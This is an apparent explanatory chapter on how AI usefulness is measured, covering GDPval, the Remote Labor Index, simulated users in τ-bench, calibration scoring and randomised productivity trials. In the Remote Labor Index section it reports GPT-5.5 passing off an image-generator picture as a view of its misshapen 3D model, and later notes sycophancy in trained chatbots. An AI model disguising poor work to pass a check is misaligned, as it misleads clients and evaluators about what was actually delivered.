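OpenAI researchers chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and 44 well-paid, mainly digital occupations within them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of these and uses them for its main results.

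The model receives a request and any files it needs, and returns a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a short film. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes an example in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a price list, and has to look up World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet.

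A grader from the same occupation then sees the model's quote beside one by a human professional, without labels, and decides which is better or declares a tie. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. This is the same kind of choice as an Arena vote, except that the grader knows the trade, has the source files and usually spends more than an hour on it. The grader can check that the prices add up and the quote meets the standards, but can't know whether the client would have bought the equipment, because nobody sends the quote.

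When the test launched in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI designed the test, so a competitor's win is reassuring. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

Presentation therefore still affected the result. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting and accuracy carefully, its win rate rose by 5 points, and the black squares that had been common in its PDFs disappeared. A readable slide is part of what the client ordered, unlike a pleasant tone in a chatbot's answer. But Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how graders are encouraged to judge as a paying customer would, instead of by superficial features. The blinding was also imperfect, because graders could sometimes have recognised a model by its style, and Grok's outputs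 occasionally included its name.

Expertise didn't remove disagreement, either. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, less often than the Berkeley students whom Chiang and colleagues asked to rejudge Arena battles, though the students had the easier task of comparing models of clearly different strength. When other experts looked again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better in 23% of their ratings.

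In the second look, the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used it. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The win rate doesn't reflect these differences in severity because it counts every loss equally.

### The cost of checking

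A model's work may look cheap until someone has to review it. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the total time if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and does the job herself when it isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time an expert needs to review its work, H is the time she needs to do the job herself, and w is the model's win rate, used as the chance that its work is good enough. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the job would take 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than working alone.

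The estimate may be too harsh, because an expert could often repair a mediocre draft instead of starting again. It may also be too generous, because it assumes the review catches every failure and leaves out the cost of any disastrous mistake that gets through. Either way, the review makes up most of the extra cost. Expert review also makes the test expensive to run. Reviewing one piece of work cost about $86 of an expert's time, whereas an entire retail conversation in τ-bench, including the simulated customer, cost about 61 cents.

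### Would a client accept the project?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses jobs that people had already done for pay. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers examples of their past work for an average of $41. The index contains 240 projects, including product animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. The median completion time was 11.5 hours, and the median price to the client was $200.

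The model receives the client's brief and input files, works on a computer with suitable software, and submits its files. It can't ask the client questions or submit a draft for comment. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, and well enough that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model succeeds.

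This sets a minimum standard as well as a comparison, but the client is imaginary, and the evaluators never contact the people who ordered the original projects. They also can't see what the work achieved, so an advertisement that looks professional can pass even if it would not have sold anything. The researchers excluded search-engine optimisation, for example, because it takes time to find out whether a website has risen in the search results.

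At launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupt files, missing parts of the job, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successful projects included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the completed projects, which changed the order of the models. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 1.7%, but GPT-5 earned $1,180 and Grok 4 $858. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. That is about half the share of projects it completed, so its successes were mostly on cheaper jobs. Because each model completed only a handful of projects, one expensive project can decide the ranking by earnings.

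Another of their measures, which they call autoflation, does include the cost of running the model:

Autoflation = 1 − (cost of doing each project by the cheapest successful method) / (cost of hiring freelancers for all of them)

Suppose freelancers charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another. A model completes the cheaper one for $50 and fails the other, so the total falls from $1,200 to $1,050, and autoflation is 12.5%. But the formula omits the cost of the failed attempt and of finding out that it failed. If a model succeeded on 16% of projects and each attempt cost $50, a client would spend more than $300 on attempts for every success, which is already above the price of a typical project in the index.

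The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two raters who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of them. Automation-rate judgements took 11.4 minutes on average, which may be enough time to notice that a video is far too short but not that a technical drawing has the wrong dimensions. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex.

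### The rise in accepted work in 2026

The automation rate has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 4.2%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for the leading model in its 6 July issue. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluation was complete. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22. It was still first, with 15.8%, on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard later that month.

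Part of this increase may come from a more generous test setup. In the first tests, the models had one hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30. Newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work so that the model could revise it. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results but has not yet studied the effect of larger budgets in detail. Better models probably still account for much of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though it already had more time and better software than the original models.

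The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. It tuned this judge to match human verdicts on older models. On the newer models, the judge put the models in roughly the right order but accepted far too much of their work:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
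| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the finished room and a crude, misshapen 3D model. The picture was supposed to be a view of that model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file. Scores for finished work are therefore harder to game than votes on answers only if someone inspects the parts of the work that matter.

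### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It ran with "xhigh" reasoning on GDPval and "medium" reasoning on the index, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 70 points. The gap between the best scores by any model on the two benchmarks was just as large.

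| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research and writing, often in office files | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Grader's question | Which piece of work is better? | Is it as good as the freelancer's, and would a client accept it? |
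| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, Manus |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro | 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 |

The grading rules can explain some of the gap between 2.5% and 71%, because a model can win a GDPval comparison with work that no client would accept if the human's work is worse. But both tests use professional work as the standard and count a tie as a success, so this should not happen often enough to explain the whole gap.

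The length of the projects is a more obvious explanation for the low scores on the index, and Brand and Burnham suggest it as one reason. GDPval results do get worse as tasks get longer. In its mid-2026 results, however, the Center for AI Safety found that models were at least as likely to succeed on index projects that had taken people a long time as on shorter ones. Models still failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recording, but finished some long programming jobs in minutes.

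The kind of work is therefore the most likely main cause. Language models have been trained on far more text and spreadsheets than animation, and they can check a paragraph more easily than the movement of a 3D object. The tools made the difference larger, because popular programs such as Photoshop did not run on the Linux computers used for the index and models had to use less capable substitutes. When a model used a separate video generator, its work also contained that generator's mistakes, such as garbled lettering.

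An office manager choosing a model to draft quotes would therefore learn more from GDPval, and the head of an animation studio more from the index. Neither score shows what share of a job a model can take over. Both tests supply complete instructions and the necessary files, or enough information to find them, while workers often have to find out what their client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5's results got worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what was missing.

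## Simulated users and how closely they match people

Models in the Remote Labor Index could not ask their clients questions. A test that allows questions needs someone to answer them. This is usually a simulated user, a language model playing a role, such as the customers in τ-bench. A fixed script would not work because a customer's reply depends on what the agent has just asked or got wrong.

### Writing the part

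The instructions for a simulated user usually have five parts. The customer below comes from a τ-bench task used in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The patient comes from *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that play patients for medical students.

- A goal, often with fallbacks. The customer has an order for more than $1,160 but only $1,131 left on a card, and wants to split the payment. If that is impossible, the customer would like to cancel the most expensive item, or else switch everything to the cheapest options, or else cancel the order.
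- Private facts, which the tested model has to ask for or look up. The patient has smoked one or two packs of cigarettes a day for 40 years.
- A persona. The patient works at a grocery store and lives with her husband and daughter. A persona can also include a mood, as Mei Davis's did.
- Rules for revealing information. The patient starts with her cough and mentions other symptoms only when the doctor asks or they become relevant.
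- A stopping rule. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sends a stop message when the conversation is over.

The simulator also needs a record of its earlier messages. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues gave each model the last ten messages and a summary, updated every four turns, of the patient's condition and earlier disclosures.

People could play the same parts, but it would take much longer. Seshadri and colleagues expected four conversations to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, people would have needed about 720 hours for the repeated runs that Yao and colleagues used to find unclear retail instructions. Paying them £12 an hour, the rate in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised chatbots, would cost about £8,600. The simulated version would cost about $2,800 at 61 cents per conversation, including the cost of running the agent. A developer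 can also repeat the simulation whenever the agent changes, without exposing a real patient to bad advice.

### A simulated reader who makes forecasts

A simulated user can also be a reader. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) aimed to train models to express the right degree of confidence, so that people know how far to rely on a text when they make a decision. Real decisions are difficult to trace back to a text, so the researchers measured the reader's forecast, the step just before the decision.

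They took questions with known answers and had a language model turn each one into an open request, such as to write a paragraph about the subject. The model in training wrote the paragraph. A simulated reader then used it to assign a probability to each possible answer to the original question. The score was

Score = ln(p)

where p is the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. The best possible score is 0, for a reader who was certain and right. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that the average score is highest only when the reader's probabilities match the true ones.

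Suppose a tourist asks a language model whether a museum opens on public holidays, and the model has seen conflicting information. In cases like this, its best guess, "open", is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the tourist becomes as confident as the answer sounds.

| Confidence in "open" | Score if open | Score if closed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
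| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 |

A text that conveys 95% confidence gains a little when the museum is open and loses far more when it is closed. A test that counted only whether the reader's preferred answer was right would give the last three texts the same score of 60%. The rule also rewards knowledge. A better-informed model that is right 90% of the time and conveys 90% confidence has an average score of −0.33.

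Before training on this score, Band and colleagues taught a small model, Llama 2 7B, to express confidence. They had it write many answers to the same request, and another model summarised them in one paragraph, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. Llama 2 then learned to write paragraphs like these. After both stages of training, it was about as accurate as models tuned for factual accuracy and better calibrated, in evaluations with both people and language models. The improvement also held for scientific and biomedical questions and for biographies, none of which were in the training data.

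Band and colleagues define a text's calibration relative to a particular reader. If the simulated reader takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and a person takes it to mean 80%, the museum answer would score −0.67 in the test but −0.78 with the person. The design therefore works only if simulated readers interpret such phrases roughly as people do.

### People in the customer's place

The most direct way to test a simulated user is to compare it with people playing the same role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

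The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. Its success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

The simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, made the agent's work easier. About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15.3%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person answered the agent's request for details with just a name and zip code, and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave all the information in full sentences and finished in three turns.

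Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 that combines four comparisons of behaviour, one of the agent's success rate, and one of ratings of the conversation. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not always better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7.

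Prompting the model to act more like a real user didn't help much either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tried only one prompt on one model, so a different prompt may work better.

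### Ratings and database checks

The participants also filled in a questionnaire after each conversation. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task, so the abstract's description of simulated feedback as "uniformly more positive" is not quite true of this model.

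τ-bench's own score, which depends on the final database and a few required facts, had almost no relation to what people thought. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were nearly the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

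The check may still have been right. A participant may have believed a promise that the agent never carried out, or strayed from her instructions and happily accepted the wrong item. Or the agent may have correctly refused a request, so the database was correct but the customer didn't get what she wanted. Earlier reviewers had also found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench. A shop that wants both correct records and satisfied customers needs to measure both.

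### Which people the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent, using only retail tasks. When they changed only the model simulating the customer, the agent's success rate on all 115 tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two developers could therefore test the same agent and report results about nine points apart because they used different models to simulate the customer.

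Next they recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, who each did four of 18 selected tasks. The researchers sorted these tasks into six levels of difficulty according to how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. They then compared people with the simulator using an average gap:

Average gap = the sum over levels of w_i × |s_i(people) − s_i(simulator)|

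Here s_i is the agent's success rate at level i, and w_i is that level's share of the conversations with people. Taking the absolute value of each difference prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulator, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
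| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and tests with the simulator did not show this gap. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version. However, all the Standard American English speakers in the study were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so dialect may not be the only cause. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

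The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators to find out who was responsible. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulators. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore work on the agent's mistakes and might overlook its difficulty with customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

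### Do simulators make agents look better or worse?

The two τ-bench studies seem to disagree about whether simulated users inflate success rates. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators do. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates were higher with the simulator than with people in the United States on moderately difficult tasks (60% vs. 39.0%) but lower on the hardest ones (0% vs. 30.8%).

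On average, though, the errors are in the same direction. The agent's success rate on the 18 tasks was 50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with all US participants. The simulated average was bound to be 50% because the researchers had chosen three tasks from each level of simulated success between 0% and 100%, but the agent still did slightly worse with people.

The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers chose them. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, then compared those same runs with the agent's results with people. The agent's success rate with people could therefore only equal or exceed the simulated rate of 0%. The agent could probably complete some of these tasks occasionally, because an agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time. When the researchers told the simulator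 to be less polite and ran it again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The overestimate on the moderate tasks is better evidence, because an underestimate was also possible there.

The simulator may still have been a real obstacle on some of the hardest tasks, for example if it made the same unhelpful request every time while people tried different things. New simulated runs on tasks chosen beforehand would distinguish this from bad luck.

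Other differences between the studies could also affect the size of the error. The studies used different agents. Zhou and colleagues also included airline tasks and discarded conversations if an automated judge decided the participant had played the part badly, which probably raised the success rate with people.

### Simulated raters

A simulated user can replace the voter as well as the customer. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited back 530 people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked to four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All four were versions of Llama:

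- an unmodified model
- a model trained on everyone's earlier ratings
- a model trained on the same ratings that also adapted to each participant's own
- a model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

People preferred both trained models to the unmodified one and liked the prompted one least. Adapting to individual ratings added little.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using their personal details and their descriptions of their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. In one test, it ranked the four conversations the participant had actually had. In another, it held its own conversations first.

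| Source of the prediction | Identified the participant's favourite |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own scores for the same conversations | 68.8% |

The last row is below 100% because people's scores did not always match their rankings. GPT-4o predicted individual people's preferences poorly, but its overall scores for the four models correlated with the human scores at 0.98 or higher. It did reverse the top two models when given people's conversations. As with the mediocre judge in Remeli and Hardt's study, individual errors largely cancel out if they don't favour a particular model.

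As a simulated user, GPT-4o favoured models that appeared early in the list. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time. People showed hardly any such bias. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so no model benefited, but without randomisation the bias might have favoured some models over others.

The simulated conversations also covered different topics. GPT-4o tended to bring up remote work or universal basic income, while some people wanted to discuss abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In conversations with people, when either the person or the chatbot became more flattering, the other tended to follow, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less flattering in its next reply. A test with simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation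 with a person.

The two trained models were also more sycophantic than the others. Participants tended to rate sycophantic conversations higher, so even a perfect simulation of their choices would have rewarded sycophancy.

### Patients who forget and ramble

τ-bench's simulated customers are too cooperative. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, deliberately made simulated patients harder to talk to. They used 300 cases, some synthetic and some from real emergency-department records. Each patient had two of six communication problems, at a mild to fairly severe level: poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety, rambling, reluctance to disclose something embarrassing, or fixed ideas from reading about symptoms online.

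A model told to act confused may invent symptoms, which would make the correct diagnosis wrong for the patient it describes. VeriSim therefore generates each reply in three steps:

1. A language model writes the reply from the patient's record, without seeing the diagnosis.
2. A checker splits the reply into medical claims and compares them with the record and a large medical vocabulary. If the patient has high blood pressure but not diabetes, it accepts "my blood pressure pill" and rejects "my diabetes pill".
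3. If the checker finds an invented fact, the first model tries again, up to two times.

The checker reduced the rate of invented facts from 24.2% to 6.7%.

Seven open-weight models played the doctor. The best of them, Qwen-2.5-72B, made the right diagnosis in 84.5% of cases with patients who communicated clearly and 69.2% with the difficult patients. The weakest, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Across all seven, accuracy dropped by 15 to 25 percentage points and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. These are older models, and current ones may do better.

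The drop also depends on how much difficulty the researchers added. A single communication problem caused a 9.7-point drop. A physician and a nurse read 300 conversations and rated the simulated patients' realism about 4 out of 5 on average, but the study involved no live patients, so it doesn't show how often real patients are this hard to understand. VeriSim is good evidence that poor communication can make a model fail even if it does well when patients communicate clearly, but it doesn't measure how accurate that model would be in a clinic.

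Comparing transcripts of simulated and human users can reveal some of the simulators' unrealistic habits. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues gave ten models the doctor's questions from 21 recorded interviews in which people had acted as patients. The actors used about 13 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that length, but Mixtral-8x7B used almost 90. All the models used fewer interjections than the actors and expressed fear, disgust and sadness more often. No model was the most human-like in every respect. Simulated users also need to do more than sound like patients, since in a medical trial with real participants, the results from simulated participants did not predict how well people would do.

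### Checks before a simulated result counts

A simulator needs to be compared with people who do the same tasks with the same agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. Developers should tune the simulator on one set of human conversations and test it on another, because otherwise it may match only the people in the first set.

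Evaluators should compare simulated users with people on whatever they want to make claims about. As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on Zhou and colleagues' index, but the agent's success rates with it matched its success rates with people about as closely as one group of participants matched another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might therefore be good enough for estimating success rates on these tasks, but not for studying how customers react to mistakes.

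A simulator can reliably rank agents only if it raises all their scores by about the same amount. Suppose agent A asks good questions and succeeds with 65% of people, while agent B relies on customers to volunteer everything and succeeds with 60%. A simulator that volunteers a lot of information might add 2 points to A's score and 14 to B's, putting B ahead by 74% to 67%. The two τ-bench studies each tested only one agent with people, so they don't show how often a simulator ranks agents in the wrong order.

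The participants should also resemble the system's future users, because the results varied so much between groups in the United States, and there must be enough of them to detect differences between agents. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 55% and 65% takes about 500 independent conversations with each agent. At the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected, that is nearly 80 hours of participants' time per agent.

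Even then, the participants are playing a role. Nobody in either τ-bench study owned the air purifier or needed the refund, and people may be more careful or less patient when the money is their own.

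## Trials that measure what happens to users

Researchers can test whether a model helps people by running a randomised trial. They assign people to conditions by chance, such as with or without a chatbot, and compare the outcomes. This takes more work than collecting votes, but the results reflect how people use the model, including when they ask it the wrong question or ignore its advice.

### How a trial isolates a model's effect

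Suppose a company offers its programmers an AI assistant, and those who accept it finish their work 20% faster than those who don't. The assistant may have helped, or the fastest programmers may have been the keenest to try it. Timing one person on the same task with and without the assistant wouldn't settle this, because she would know the solution the second time. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the two groups will have about the same skill and enthusiasm, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The treatment effect is then

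Treatment effect = average result with the model − average result in the comparison condition

A trial's result depends on what the model is compared with. A chatbot that helps patients more than no information may still help them less than the health website they would otherwise have read. Researchers can also compare two models by giving each to a different group, so each person uses only one model and never has to say which is better.

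Researchers should choose the outcome before they see any results. If they measure 20 things that the model doesn't affect, they can expect one of them to show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold. Many therefore preregister their plans, which means publishing them in advance. The outcome also has to mean the same thing in every condition. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can increase the number of lines of code or completed tasks without making anyone more productive, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one job into several. If the benefit or harm could take time to appear, researchers also need to follow up days or weeks later.

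### Accepted suggestions and time saved

Companies that sell coding assistants can easily record how often programmers accept a suggestion. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the acceptance rate predicts how much an assistant helps. The study gave 243 people in the United States, about 80% of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had an assistant that completed their code as they typed, others had one in a chat window, and 39 had none. A program checked each solution with hidden tests.

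Without an assistant, people took 400 seconds per task on average. The table gives the results for three families of models. The acceptance rates are for the autocomplete versions only.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Users' rating of its helpfulness, out of 10 | Time per task, compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
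| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people about a minute per task, while the smaller CodeLlama-7b saved them no time. Yet people accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and found it less helpful. Some complained that its suggestions had little to do with their code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat version also took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others.

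Most groups had only 25 to 35 people, so several of these differences could be due to chance. If the two CodeLlama models were equally acceptable, a gap as large as 5% against 9% would appear about 19% of the time. Even the larger model's time saving over no assistant was not statistically significant. The best evidence that the larger model was more useful than the smaller one is that its users in the chat groups finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% interval: 2.8% to 38.7%).

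GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures, so acceptance rates identified the most useful of the three models. The abstract's claim that preferences "do not correlate" with performance is therefore too strong for so few models. But a developer who relied on acceptance rates to choose between the two CodeLlama models would probably have picked the wrong one.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. CodeLlama-34b did better than CodeLlama-7b on this measure, which is consistent with the time savings. People often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it, so checking even a minute later can make the measure more informative.

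Scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test, generally put the models in the right order but exaggerated the differences between them. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's, but its users were only 8.3% faster, and the interval ran from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o's users were not faster than GPT-3.5's by a statistically significant margin, although they gave their model the highest rating, 6.9. That comparison is weaker because the researchers added the GPT-4o group later and did not assign people to it at random. None of the models, all now obsolete, significantly increased the number of tasks people completed in 35 minutes.

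### Feeling faster while working slower

The students in that trial were solving small, self-contained problems. Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task, so each developer worked under both conditions.

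The outcome was the time that developers reported spending on a task, including any changes after another developer had reviewed the code. The review helped to keep quality similar in both conditions, because these projects rarely accept careless work. The researchers calculated

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They also asked experts to predict the result. The last column applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

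| Source of the figure | Change in time | 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers worked more slowly with AI but still thought it had sped them up, so asking them whether it saved time would have produced the wrong answer. They could usually tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of AI, and experience with the tools during the study hardly corrected that mistake.

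Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Measuring output in lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain from AI, though some of the extra code may have added useful features.

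The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with only 16 developers and a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Tasks took 34% longer with AI in the raw averages, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and their developers already knew them well, so an assistant could help them less than it would help a newcomer. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of the speedup a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

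The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's assistants. The gap between perceived and measured speed may well persist, because a more capable assistant doesn't make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without it.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can carry out a whole programming task (METR, 2026). It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and recorded more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

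The bigger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 on his own. Another did not complete any of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

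A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks where it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. Using AI for everything would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If she withholds three of the four tasks where it helps, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it. The trial would measure a saving of only 7%, even though a coin toss decided whether she could use AI on each task she submitted.

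METR thinks the true speedup from AI tools was probably larger than its estimates because some developers were unwilling to work without them. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up their tools. Some ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task took. METR also thinks the speedup had grown since early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

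A study with no comparison group has to estimate how the work would have gone without AI. METR (2026) asked a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and guess how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By these estimates, AI made the work about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the real productivity gain was substantially lower. Some of the work may have been worth doing only because AI made it quick, so doing it ten times as fast doesn't make the person ten times as productive. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they created with AI as well as how much time it saved. Their answers are still guesses about what they would have done without AI, and the developers in the first trial had guessed badly.

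### Good medical answers, poor decisions

Most programming work has no agreed right answer, but doctors can agree on one for each case in a trial of medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a preregistered trial published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

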